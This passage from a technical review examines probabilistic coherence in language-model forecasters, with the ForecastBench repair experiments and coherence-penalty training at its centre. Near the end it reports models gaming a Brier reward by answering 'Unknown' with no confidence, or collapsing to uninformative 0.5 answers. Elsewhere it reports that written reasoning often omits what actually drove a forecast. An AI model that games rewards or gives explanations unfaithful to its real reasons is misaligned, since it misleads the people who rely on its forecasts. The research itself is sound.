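Every answer is pulled towards 0.5, and the pull is stronger when N is small. If N is 8 and β is 1, s is 0.1. With true beliefs of 0.40 for A, 0.20 for "B but not A" and 0.60 for "A or B", the average answers are 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58, and the formula above gives 0.10 instead of 0. Each answer the formula adds contributes s and each one it subtracts removes s, so s remains when it adds one more answer than it subtracts.

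Applied to a partition with k members, the same algebra gives an average total of

1 + (k − 2)s.

For a negation pair, k is 2 and the pull cancels out, because it raises the less likely side by as much as it lowers the other. For larger partitions, the excess grows with each added member, and averaging more runs doesn't reduce it. This roughly fits the GPT-5.1 results, where negation violations were mostly random and partition violations were mostly systematic. It would also explain the same contrast among the intelligence analysts.

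The pull towards 0.5 less easily explains the size of the violations. For a partition of four, a systematic miss of 0.41 would need an s of about 0.2, which means GPT-5.1 would give a probability of 0.2 to something it considered impossible. Larger partitions would need a smaller s. The squared violations also don't show whether the sums were too high or too low. So the pull towards 0.5 may be part of the cause, but probably isn't all of it. Another cause may be that a run researching one candidate finds mostly evidence of that candidate's strengths, so each run overrates its own candidate.

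If the pull is real, projection only partly corrects it. Suppose the underlying beliefs are 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and s is 0.1. The average answers are then 0.66, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, which sum to 1.20. Euclidean projection subtracts 0.05 from each, giving 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13. This reduces the total squared distance from the original beliefs from 0.021 to 0.011, but it moves the favourite's probability further from 0.70. Subtracting s from each average answer and dividing by 1 − 2s would recover the beliefs exactly, but requires knowing s.

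Zhu and Griffiths point out that their data fit a rival account equally well, in which random errors corrupt the imagined cases and there is no prior. They favour the Bayesian account because of a mathematical parallel between next-word prediction and Bayesian inference. Alur and colleagues also find that models hedge towards 0.5, but think later training on human feedback is the more likely cause.

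Evidence from newer models is mixed. If the pull toward 0.5 causes violations, stretching forecasts away from 0.5 should reduce them. Stretching clearly improved the AIA Forecaster's accuracy, but when Yuan and colleagues applied the same correction to single runs of GPT-5.1, their combined measure of negation and partition violations rose by 28%. This result doesn't rule out the sampler, because stretching also magnifies noise.

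In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models on synthetic records with known exact probabilities. Potash checked whether each model's probability for an event equalled the average of its conditional probabilities over a hidden variable, weighted by the model's probability for each value of that variable. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about two and three percentage points for a forecast near 0.5. The models passed almost all simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of a set of alternatives summed to 1. Models that reasoned for longer were no more coherent. Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, because repeated runs of one prompt can't separate persistent incoherence from noise due to rewording.

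These results suggest that current models can do the arithmetic when given the evidence. They don't test the sampler's main prediction, that the excess grows with the number of extra terms. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a later experiment on separate and joint questions that includes one of the formulas from Zhu and Griffiths's study. But that formula has two plus signs and two minus signs, so the sampler predicts zero on average and the test can't detect the pull.

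Jhang also studied asking for several estimates in a single answer, which takes less compute than repeated runs. In one example, a model gave five estimates between 0.5% and 5% with a weighted mean of 1.925%, almost the same as its direct answer of 2%. The estimates aren't independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. On problems with a known Bayesian answer, asking the model to weight its estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with unweighted estimates.

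### Asking related questions together

Putting related questions in the same prompt attacks systematic incoherence more directly, because the model can check each answer against the others. Andrews and Sarkar tried three groupings of their 14 stock-return events with GPT-OSS-120B:

- Pairing each event with its complement significantly lowered the arbitrage profit.
- Pairing events that overlapped or excluded each other, without either implying the other, significantly raised it.
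- Asking about all 14 events at once brought it almost to zero, with what remained about the size of rounding error.

The first two groupings both put two questions in each prompt, so the number of questions can't explain why their effects went in opposite directions. The probabilities of an event and its complement must sum to 1, which gives the model an exact equation to satisfy. A loosely related event adds text to the prompt without fixing either answer, so it may act more like the irrelevant notes. When the prompt includes all 14 events, the model can estimate the probabilities of the four basic ranges first and add them up to get the rest.

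*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar effect on real-world questions. Filbry and colleagues built 30 groups of related events from ForecastBench questions and looked for Dutch books against three models. When each question went to a separate chat, more than half the groups had Dutch books in almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions in a group shared one dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. With so few groups, the true rate for Gemini could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules but fail across chats because nothing connects one chat to another.

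### What joint questioning leaves open

Neither experiment shows that joint questioning makes forecasts more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar judged the groupings by arbitrage profit, and Filbry and colleagues tested only coherence. A model can satisfy the negation rule by answering one question and subtracting that probability from 1 to answer the other, which adds no information about the event.

Asking about related events together could waste information. Suppose separate forecasts for an event and its negation have independent errors that average zero, each with variance σ². Averaging the event's forecast with one minus the negation's forecast cuts the error variance to σ²/2. If the model instead answers both questions together and gets the second answer by subtracting the first from one, the pair is coherent but the error variance is still σ². Projection can't then reduce the error, because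 it only changes incoherent forecasts. But considering the alternatives side by side might improve the model's first answer. Only a comparison of accuracy can show which effect is larger.

In a small test, Jhang had a model give probabilities for three exhaustive options in one response, then rescaled them to sum to 1. The rescaled answers did better on one measure of error in some conditions, but the preregistered experiment did not confirm an improvement in accuracy.

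Asking questions together also works only within a prompt, and most forecasts for different users come from different prompts. Suppose one user asks about all the candidates in an election, and the model gives the favourite a probability of 0.60. Another user asks the same questions in a new session, and the model gives the same candidate 0.50. Each set of forecasts is coherent, so neither user sees anything wrong, but a bettor could profit by buying at 0.50 and selling at 0.60.

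An operator could reduce the problem by always asking the model a standard list of questions and showing each user only the answer they wanted. The operator would need to know the related questions in advance and would still have to store the answers, since a new run might produce different ones. Filbry and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI systems that do scientific research, with an explicit record of the system's current probabilities that carries over between conversations. They leave building it to future work.

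## A controlled comparison of repairs on ForecastBench

Yuan and colleagues tested most of these repairs on the same ForecastBench questions, with GPT-5.1 as the base forecaster. They compared projection, a ten-run ensemble, two statistical corrections and a prompt that required coherent forecasts. They also built their own repair, in which a second language model reads the reasoning traces for all the forecasts in a group of related questions and then revises each forecast.

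They use the election pair to argue for reading the traces. Projection moves 0.40 and 0.50 to 0.45 whether the higher number came from careful analysis of the polls or from a misread headline. A model that reads both traces might identify the more reliable forecast, or combine evidence that neither run had in full.

### How the second model revises a forecast

For each target question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions: the negation, a chain of nested events that includes the target and, in some cases, at least two alternatives that form a partition with the target. Another model checks these groups and discards faulty ones. Of the 1,587 target questions in the test set, 1,580 kept a negation and 1,562 kept a nested chain, but only 369 kept a partition, so the partition results come from about a quarter of the target questions.

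GPT-5.1 researches each question in a cluster separately, using the search service Perplexity, and returns a probability, a brief explanation, up to five reasons for each answer and up to five unresolved uncertainties. The reasoning trace is everything except the probability, so it is a short summary of the research.

The second model is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model released in April 2026. For each question, its prompt contains the text, probability and trace of every question in the cluster. The model answers only "yes" or "no", without writing any reasoning first, and the revised forecast comes from the probabilities it assigns to those two words:

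revised forecast = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no")).

Since the model handles each question in a separate pass, no step forces the revised forecasts to cohere. Training has to produce that. It minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

0.33 × accuracy + 0.34 × proximity + 0.33 × incoherence.

The accuracy term is the Brier score on the target questions. The proximity term is the mean squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts across all questions in the cluster. The incoherence term averages the violations of the cluster's relations, with violations squared for negations and partitions and multiplied by five for nested chains. The related questions enter only the proximity and incoherence terms because training doesn't use their outcomes.

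The table applies this loss to the election pair, with the 1% question as the target.

| Revised forecasts | Loss if the candidate wins by 3% | Loss if the candidate is defeated |
|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.50), unchanged | 0.284 | 0.218 |
| (0.45, 0.45), as in projection | 0.101 | 0.068 |
| (0.60, 0.45) | 0.060 | 0.126 |

Any coherent pair avoids a penalty of 0.165. Among coherent pairs, the loss depends mostly on accuracy. The proximity term does little to limit changes to the target forecast, because in an average cluster of about seven questions, the target accounts for the whole accuracy term but only about a seventh of the proximity term.

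Yuan and colleagues trained the model three times with different random seeds and reported the average result.

### Dates, questions and scoring

The training questions came from ForecastBench releases between 2 March 2025 and 15 February 2026 and had all resolved before 1 March. The validation questions, used to choose which version of the trained model to keep, came from releases between 1 March and 26 April and had resolved before 10 May. The test questions came from releases between 10 May and 5 July 2026. All of these questions came after GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff, and the test questions also came after the Qwen model's release, so neither model could have memorised the test outcomes.

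The test set contains 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, ForecastBench takes market questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and generates dataset questions by filling templates with time series such as stock prices and economic statistics. Yuan and colleagues followed the benchmark's usual practice of scoring the two groups separately and averaging the results, so each market question counts about 5.5 times as much as each dataset question.

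ForecastBench also asks many of the dataset questions for several dates at once, and the test set keeps every version that had resolved. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports up to eight dates per question, from one week to ten years ahead. Two forecasts of the same share price a few weeks apart will often be right or wrong together, but the significance tests treat them as independent, which makes the p-values somewhat too small. The effect is probably modest, because the 243 market questions carry half the weight and so contribute most of the statistical noise.

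The scores below are plain Brier scores, so they can't be compared with those on ForecastBench's public leaderboard, which corrects for question difficulty. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the leaderboard switched in March 2026 from a difficulty-adjusted Brier score to an index equal to 100 × (1 − √adjusted score).

### The main result

| Measure | GPT-5.1 alone | After revision | Change |
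|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, target questions | 0.1517 | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| – market questions only | 0.1451 | 0.1291 | −11.1% |
| – dataset questions only | 0.1582 | 0.1460 | −7.7% |
| Brier score, negated questions | 0.1765 | 0.1411 | −20.0% |
| Negation, mean squared violation | 0.0468 | 0.0052 | −88.9% |
| Partition, mean squared violation | 0.2237 | 0.0220 | −90.2% |
| Nesting, mean violation | 0.0186 | 0.0032 | −82.5% |

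Revision improved accuracy and coherence on both kinds of question and with all three seeds. The 9.3% improvement in Brier score has a p-value of 0.0012. If the test statistic is roughly normal, the 95% interval for the improvement is about 4% to 15%, so the estimate is fairly imprecise.

The revised forecasts are still not coherent. The sum of the probabilities typically differs from 1 by 0.15 for a partition and by 0.07 for a negation pair. A user who needs exact coherence would also have to project the revised forecasts.

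Forecasts for the negated questions improved most, though training never used those questions' outcomes. They had more room to improve because GPT-5.1 forecast them less well to begin with. The incoherence term also pulls each negation's forecast towards 1 minus the forecast for its target, so most of what the model learns about the target carries over to the negation.

### Repairs that ignore the traces

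The next table compares the alternatives. The last column gives the p-value for the difference in Brier score from the full method.

| Method | Brier score | Change | Negation violation | Partition violation | Nesting violation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.1375 | −9.32% | −89% | −90% | −83% | – |
| Ten-run ensemble | 0.1417 | −6.57% | −76% | −21% | −53% | 0.21 |
| Projection | 0.1474 | −2.79% | −100% | −100% | −100% | 0.0014 |
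| James–Stein shrinkage | 0.1503 | −0.88% | −15% | −1% | −24% | 0.0010 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1542 | +1.68% | +61% | −5% | +5% | 0.0024 |
| GPT-5.1 told the constraints | 0.1577 | +3.98% | −100% | −100% | −100% | 0.0006 |

Projection made the target forecasts slightly more accurate on this test, although according to the study's abstract it "can degrade accuracy". The paper gives no p-value for projection against the unrepaired forecasts, so the 2.79% improvement may be due to chance, but there is no sign here that projection reduced accuracy.

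Most of the improvement was on questions not scored in the table. Projection sets the forecast for each negated question to exactly 1 minus the forecast for its target, so the two have the same squared error. The negated questions' Brier score must therefore have fallen by about a sixth, from 0.176 to about 0.147, while the targets' score improved by less than 3%. An uneven split like this is to be expected, because the guarantee covers only the total.

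James–Stein shrinkage pulls noisy estimates towards a common value, and pulls them further when the noise is large compared with the spread of the estimates. Yuan and colleagues pulled each forecast towards the mean of its cluster, which is an odd choice for logically related questions. If an event has a probability of 0.90 and its negation 0.10, their mean is 0.50, and moving both forecasts towards it makes both less informative. Letting the amount of shrinkage depend on each question's own noise did a little better, with a gain of 1.64%, while shrinking on the log-odds scale made the Brier score 2.31% worse. The poor results are evidence against shrinking towards the cluster mean more than against shrinkage in general.

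A fourth variant multiplied every forecast by the same number slightly below 1. Nesting violations are differences between forecasts, so they shrink in the same proportion as the forecasts. They fell by 4.94%, so the multiplier was about 0.951. This small reduction cut the squared partition violation by 20%, which could happen only if the probabilities in a partition usually summed to well over 1. Working backwards from the published figures gives an average sum of about 1.28 for partitions and 1.03 for negation pairs, which fits the pull towards 0.5 that Zhu and Griffiths described. These high sums may also explain part of projection's gain, since projection lowers forecasts when a partition sums to more than 1, and lowering all forecasts by 5% improved the Brier score by 1.21%.

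Platt scaling with the same √3 factor that had helped the AIA Forecaster made accuracy worse. Alur and colleagues had applied it to the mean of ten runs, whereas here it was applied to a single run and also amplified that run's noise. GPT-5.1 was also told that it was "a well-calibrated forecaster" and that scoring would penalise overconfidence, though models often hedge under such instructions too.

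The comparison leaves out two combinations that would take little extra compute. One is stretching the ten-run mean, which is how the correction was applied before. The other is projecting the ten-run mean, which would remove every violation without raising the cluster's total squared error. Since the ensemble already scored 0.1417, either would be a stronger comparison than any of the methods tested.

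### Telling the model to be coherent

For the last row of the table, Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a whole cluster of questions at once, with the background to each question, its own earlier probabilities and a list of constraints. They asked it to reconsider the probabilities and return a set that satisfied every constraint. It always did so, but its forecasts became less accurate.

One likely reason is that GPT-5.1 could neither search nor see the traces. It could replace researched forecasts with fresh guesses, which seem to have been worse. Projection started from the same probabilities and met the same constraints with the smallest possible changes. It scored 0.1474, compared with 0.1577 for GPT-5.1.

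When GPT-5.1 was given the traces, it became more accurate but hardly more coherent. In this separate test, it read the same material as the Qwen model and forecast one question at a time, with no training and no list of constraints. Its Brier score fell to 0.1428, a 5.83% improvement, but nesting violations fell by only 2% and the other two kinds by about a fifth. The other prompt, which made GPT-5.1 perfectly coherent but less accurate, differed in more than the traces, so comparing the two is not a clean test of the traces' value.

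Alur and colleagues found a similar result when they asked a language model to merge ten forecasts of the same question. A supervisor that only read the forecasts and their reasoning scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean's 0.1140. A supervisor that could also run new searches to settle disagreements scored 0.1125. In both studies, a model without additional training that only read existing forecasts and reasoning did better than a single run but no better than the simple mean.

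### Which parts of the method improve accuracy

Yuan and colleagues also removed one part of their method at a time and retrained the model. The p-values again compare each version's Brier score with the full method's.

| Version | Brier score | Change | Negation violation | Partition violation | Nesting violation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.1375 | −9.32% | −89% | −90% | −83% | – |
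| Without the incoherence term | 0.1370 | −9.69% | −52% | −67% | −37% | 0.70 |
| Without related questions | 0.1382 | −8.88% | −72% | −57% | −50% | 0.78 |
| Without reasoning traces | 0.1476 | −2.67% | −85% | −87% | −79% | 0.0002 |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with traces | 0.1428 | −5.83% | −22% | −19% | −2% | 0.17 |

Dropping the incoherence term improved the Brier score by 0.0006, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.70). This does not prove that the term has no effect. Under the same normal approximation as before, the 95% interval for its effect runs from improving the Brier score by 0.0023 to worsening it by 0.0034. At the favourable end, the term would account for about a sixth of the full method's gain of 0.0141.

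The term did make the forecasts more coherent. With it, the mean squared partition violation was 0.022 instead of 0.075, and nesting violations were less than a third as large. So a developer can train for coherence in this way with little or no loss of accuracy. Training without the term and then projecting would give exact coherence, but the study doesn't test whether the target forecasts would become less accurate.

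In the version without related questions, the model read ten separate GPT-5.1 runs on the target question instead of one run on each question in a cluster. The incoherence term now penalized differences among the revised forecasts for the ten runs. Only the first run's revised forecast counts toward the score, so nothing is averaged after the model answers. Accuracy was nearly the same as with the full method. The interval is wider here, and related questions could improve the score by as much as 0.0054 or worsen it by as much as 0.0040.

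It makes sense that ten traces on one question would do about as well as seven on related ones, because a search about whether a candidate will win by 5% turns up much the same news as one about whether they will win by 1%. Accuracy seems to depend mainly on how much evidence reaches the second model, and little on the logical relations between the questions.

Using related questions takes far fewer searches than averaging when the goal is to make a whole cluster more coherent. The full method revises a cluster with about seven searches. To improve coherence by averaging, Yuan and colleagues had to run every question ten times, or about 72 searches, and the result was still much less coherent than the full method's. The gap is smaller for a user who wants only the target forecast, which takes seven searches and a trained model with the full method, or ten searches and a simple mean with averaging.

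Removing the traces was the only change that clearly hurt accuracy. The model still saw every question and probability in the cluster and still trained on outcomes, and its forecasts became almost as coherent as the full method's. But its Brier score was 0.1476, practically the same as the 0.1474 from projection, which applies a fixed formula to the same probabilities. This suggests that little more accuracy can be gained from the probabilities alone.

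### What the ablations cannot separate

Every version that combined training on outcomes with reasoning traces scored between 0.137 and 0.138. Neither seems to be enough alone, since outcome training without traces gained 2.67% and traces without training gained 5.83%. However, the 5.83% gain comes from a different, more capable model, whose score isn't significantly worse than the full method's.

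Three further experiments would help separate the effects of training, outcomes and multiple traces. Giving the traces to an untrained Qwen model would show what the training adds. Training a Qwen model on proximity and incoherence alone would show what the outcomes add, since the study has no version trained without them. Training a model to read only the target's own trace would show whether the method needs several traces. If that model also scored about 0.138, the method would be correcting single forecasts, and coherence would be a separate benefit.

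*Future-as-Label* (2026) offers some independent support for the role of outcomes. Training a model on resolved questions improved its forecasts more than asking repeatedly and taking the median did, and the trained model also beat a much larger untrained model with 235 billion parameters.

Even over plain averaging, the full method's advantage in accuracy is small, at 0.0042 over the ten-run ensemble, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.0023 to 0.0107. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 achieves about 70% of the full method's gain in accuracy, with no related questions and no training. The full method is clearly better than the ensemble only in coherence.

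Yuan and colleagues conclude that all three ingredients are needed to improve both accuracy and coherence. That is fair if the goal is a single model that reaches these levels of both. But it does not imply that coherence made the forecasts more accurate, and the version trained without the incoherence term is good evidence that it didn't.

Training that version reduced violations by 37% to 67%, even with no reward for coherence. Some of this is noise reduction, because a model that reads seven traces is less affected by one bad search. But noise reduction can't explain all of it, since the version that never saw a related question cut the squared partition violation by 57%, while averaging the same number of runs cut it by only 21%.

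Outcome training probably also corrected forecasts that were too high. Exactly one member of a partition happens, so if forecasts match outcomes on average, the probabilities in a partition must sum to 1 on average. A model can learn this from outcomes alone. GPT-5.1's probabilities summed to about 1.28 per partition, well above 1. Outcome training reduced the partition violation by 53% to 77% across the three seeds.

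### Leaked outcomes as another explanation for the traces

Traces can also contain information that a forecaster shouldn't have. Some of the training questions date from March 2025, eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 must have forecast them after the fact. In such a test, the search service has to exclude everything published after the forecast date.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) show in *ForecastGym* that date filters on search can fail badly. They recorded what four search services returned for open prediction-market questions, then repeated some of the searches for 60 of those questions after they had settled. Even with date filters on, the new results all but stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. A judge also flagged 10% of the questions on the original, live results, so a few of these cases will be false alarms. One cause is that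 websites rewrite pages but keep the old date, for example when a match preview becomes a report of the score. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 with live results from one service, and 0.080 with filtered results from another service after the questions had settled.

Tao and colleagues did not test Perplexity. Yuan and colleagues also went beyond a simple date filter, excluding pages published or updated after a question's release and blocking prediction-market sites. They report no check for leaks. Alur and colleagues checked the AIA Forecaster's ForecastBench results for leaks, and removing every suspicious question changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

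This leak might not affect all the methods equally, so it could change their ranking as well as inflate their scores. GPT-5.1 was instructed to ignore anything that happened after the forecast date. If it mentioned a leaked fact in a trace but left it out of its probability, a second model trained on outcomes could learn to rely on such facts. That would make traces look more useful than they would be for real forecasts. Nothing in the results shows that this happened. Running the trained model on questions that are still open would show whether it did.

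The reasoning traces also omit some of what influences a forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), removing an influential source from a model's prompt often changed its forecast but not its written reasoning. Forecasts were also largely fixed before the reasoning began. A trace may therefore contain useful evidence and still be a poor guide to why the model chose its number. This weakens the idea that readers can tell from a trace how far to trust the forecast.

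### How far the results extend

The study uses one base forecaster, and repairs such as projection would do less for a more coherent system. Forecasting systems do differ in coherence. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, compared nine systems and could tell 26 of the 36 pairs apart by consistency. The choice of search service may also matter. Tao and colleagues found that switching services moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, three times the gain from the full method in this study.

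All the questions come from one benchmark, and the dataset questions follow the same templates in training and testing. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that developers now know these templates and can train for them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the comparison, but its objection applies to any method that learns from past ForecastBench outcomes. A model could learn how often a certain kind of share price rises and appear to forecast better without improving at anything else. However, the gain was larger on market questions, which counts against this explanation because those questions mostly concern one-off events.

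The coherence results are even narrower, because the test measured violations of the same three relations the model trained on (negations, partitions and nested chains), in questions written by the same generator. Yuan and colleagues did not test relations left out of training, such as conjunction or conditional probability. That matters because the betting corrections that fixed negation on GPT-4o-mini made conjunctions worse. Forecasts from different clusters may still contradict each other, and Yuan and colleagues say that cost kept them from reconciling large numbers of forecasts at once.

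Two of the four researchers, both lead authors, work at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm that uses AI forecasts to trade. Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say* reports that the firm's AI-driven fund has more than $4.5 billion. The firm has an interest in showing that its methods work, though the researchers' paper contains the ablations that are the strongest evidence against a central role for coherence. No other group appears to have published a replication or a reply.

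## Training the forecaster itself to be coherent

The repairs so far leave the base forecaster unchanged. Even the fine-tuned Qwen model in the ForecastBench comparison only revises GPT-5.1's answers, so each target question still needs a cluster of related questions, about seven searches and a second model. Training the forecaster's own weights would do that work in advance. Ideally, its answers to the 1% question and the 5% question would then fit together even if different people asked them and the answers were never compared. But training also changes answers that nobody has checked, and a model can become coherent in ways that make it useless.

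### Turning a violation into a training signal

Training on outcomes has to wait for questions to resolve. A developer can penalise incoherence immediately, because whoever writes the related questions already knows the logic that connects them. For a negation pair, a simple loss is half the violation:

L = ½ |p(A) + p(not A) − 1|.

This loss is also the profit that a bettor with one unit to stake could make by arbitrage. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* trains on this loss and takes each forecast from the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. These probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient descent works. A model that writes out its reasoning before stating a number would probably need reinforcement learning, with the loss as a negative reward.

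For a general set of events, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the full arbitrage profit, as defined in the first section, as the penalty. This loss penalizes every incoherence among the forecasts, while a list of separate checks can miss some. If the bettor's best stakes are unique, with bᵢ* on event i, the derivative of the loss with respect to the forecast for that event is −bᵢ*. Training therefore raises the forecast for each event the bettor bets on and lowers the forecast for each event the bettor bets against. In the stock example from the first section, training would push the forecasts for the two narrow ranges up and the forecast for the wide range down, with gradients of equal size.

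Training that pushes two probabilities equally can still move them by different amounts, because a model's output passes through a function that flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.95 and "not A" 0.35, and training can adjust the log-odds of each separately. A small step moves each forecast in proportion to [p(1 − p)]², so the 0.35 initially moves 23 times as far as the 0.95. When the two reach a sum of 1, they are about 0.90 and 0.10, whereas Euclidean projection would give 0.80 and 0.20. Real networks share weights between questions, so the numbers would differ, but the calculation suggests that this kind of training favours the more confident answer, whether or not it was better informed.

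Andrews proposes, without experiments, generating events from a known list of atoms, such as combinations of tomorrow's weather in Boston and New York, and describing each event in several ways so that the penalty also covers inconsistencies between wordings. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for training on relations between answers, including relations unrelated to probability. They describe three options: requiring consistency as a hard constraint, adding a penalty with an adjustable weight, or training the model towards the nearest distribution that satisfies the constraint. They base their argument on earlier work and report no new experiments.

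*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the idea to a model's successive predictions. Its loss compares short-horizon predictions with long-horizon ones, training one side while holding the other fixed. The paper proves that a small enough loss makes the predictions approximately a martingale, meaning that the current forecast equals the average of the forecasts that follow it. This extends the expected-evidence relation over time. Andrews reports that Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced violations of this property by fine-tuning on such a loss, and that Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed rewarding forecasters for consistency during training.

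### Coherent forecasters that know nothing

Answering 0.5 to everything passes several of the consistency checks and also produces a martingale. Training can lead a model to this strategy gradually. If a model moves every forecast halfway to 0.5, the negation pair (0.80, 0.30) becomes (0.65, 0.40), and its violation falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The same shift halves every violation among negation, paraphrase and nested pairs. The model can therefore halve its loss on all three relations without learning how any two events are connected.

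Partitions and the conditional-probability relation work against hedging. For example, four forecasts that sum to 1 would sum to 1.5 after the same shift.

A forecaster can pass even these tests by picking one atom at random and giving probability 1 to every event that happens under it and 0 to every other event. These forecasts are a corner of the coherent set, so no bettor can profit for certain and the loss is zero. Giving every atom the same probability is just as coherent. Because the loss is zero across the whole coherent set, training on it can bring a model into the set but cannot then move it towards the true probabilities.

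High confidence can also hide incoherence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured a Qwen reasoning model's confidence in its own answers to factual questions. Some questions had two steps, and answering the whole question correctly required getting the second step right. Confidence in the whole answer therefore shouldn't exceed confidence in the second step when the model is given the first. The model's stated confidences were nearly all close to 1 and broke this rule only 4.9% of the time. When the researchers instead measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, it broke the rule on 31% of questions.

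In a partition check, the model's stated confidences in its different answers to a question should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by 5.06 on average because the model was nearly certain of each answer in turn. A training set with only nesting and paraphrase pairs could miss this problem almost entirely.

### A training experiment on factual claims

Most of the direct evidence on training a model against betting profits comes from *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* by Daniel Dragonevskiy. Its experiments use claims that are already true or false and claims about fictional things, but no forecasts of future events.

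Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to answer factual questions correctly. A second version had the same training plus a penalty equal to the betting profit on two relations. The first relation was negation, and the second required the same probability for a claim whether it was posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian or a true-or-false question in English.

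Over four runs, the median profit on held-out negation pairs was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it. But accuracy was lower with the penalty, at 78.9% instead of 86.2% on held-out facts and 70.4% instead of 95.0% on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Two of the four runs collapsed, with accuracy on the chain questions no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of coherent but useless forecasts: ones that were all 0.5, and extreme ones that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

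The next experiment added a Brier term for claims with a known truth value t, where t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The full loss was

loss on factual questions + 0.3 × betting profit + 0.5 × (p − t)².

The Brier term also covered negated claims, with 1 − t in place of t, but left out the fictional claims. The table gives averages over ten runs for each version with factual training. Profits are per unit staked. The training did not include transitivity (if X is older than Y and Y is older than Z, then X is older than Z).

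| Measure on held-out material | Before fine-tuning | Facts only | Facts and Brier term | Facts, Brier term and profit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median profit | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Two formats, mean profit | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity, mean profit | 0.0036 | 0.020 | not given | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | not given | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chain questions | 73.0% | 94.0% | not given | 91.4% |

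With factual training alone, the sum of the model's probabilities for a typical claim and its negation was off from 1 by 0.56. With the full loss, it was off by only 0.003. The Brier term accounts for part of this improvement because it also trains the model on negated claims. The profit penalty, not the Brier term, improved agreement between formats.

The differences in accuracy between the full loss and factual training are within the variation between runs. The results are therefore evidence that a model can become more coherent with little loss of accuracy, but they don't show that coherence makes it more accurate. Even a clear gain in accuracy would be hard to attribute to coherence, because the Brier term gives the model extra information about which claims are true.

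It's also unclear how much the Brier term did to prevent collapse. Four runs that combined the term with the original penalty weight of 1 stayed accurate, so the lower weight wasn't essential. But the second experiment also introduced checkpoints every 200 steps and kept the one that scored best on a validation set, which could hide a later collapse. Even with both safeguards, two of the ten main runs failed the stability criteria, one of them narrowly.

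The method partly transferred to other models. On Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, accuracy on facts was 82.2% with the full loss and 77.6% with factual training alone. The median negation profit fell almost to zero, but a minority of large contradictions remained, and the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. The probabilities of a statement and its negation therefore still missed a sum of 1 by 0.15 on average. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one of four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts. Halving the weight on the profit penalty or raising the weight on the Brier term avoided this in four further runs.

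The choice of claims limits what these results imply for forecasting. The right probability for a known fact is 0 or 1, and Dragonevskiy considers about 0.5 the honest answer for a fictional claim. The training data therefore contains few cases where the right answer is something like 0.30, the kind of intermediate probability that a forecaster mostly has to give. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its pre-registered criteria exist only in dated files that the author kept.

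### Testing the remedies

Scoring outcomes addresses the problem most directly, because a proper score is best on average when the forecasts match the true probabilities, which are coherent. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.80, and the model gives it 0.80 and its negation 0.30. With the weights above, hedging by answering 0.5 to both would reduce the profit penalty by 0.015 but add 0.085 to the expected Brier term, so the total loss would rise. If the true probability is 0.60 and the model answers 0.60 and 0.50, hedging reduces the penalty by the same 0.015 and adds only 0.005 to the Brier term, so the total loss falls. Correcting the negation to 0.40 would lower it further, but training in small steps might reach the hedge first.

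A proper score doesn't always prevent evasive answers either. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models to name an outcome and state their confidence in it. When the only reward was a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. That score gives no penalty for a wrong answer at zero confidence and little reward for a correct answer at low confidence. Adding a separate reward for correct answers cut the share to about 4%.

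Outcomes also provide a training signal only for questions that have resolved. Because questions include dates, a forecaster could learn to give informative answers about next month and 0.5 for everything in 2030. A coherence penalty on the distant questions would not prevent this, and the outcomes that could reveal it would arrive years later.

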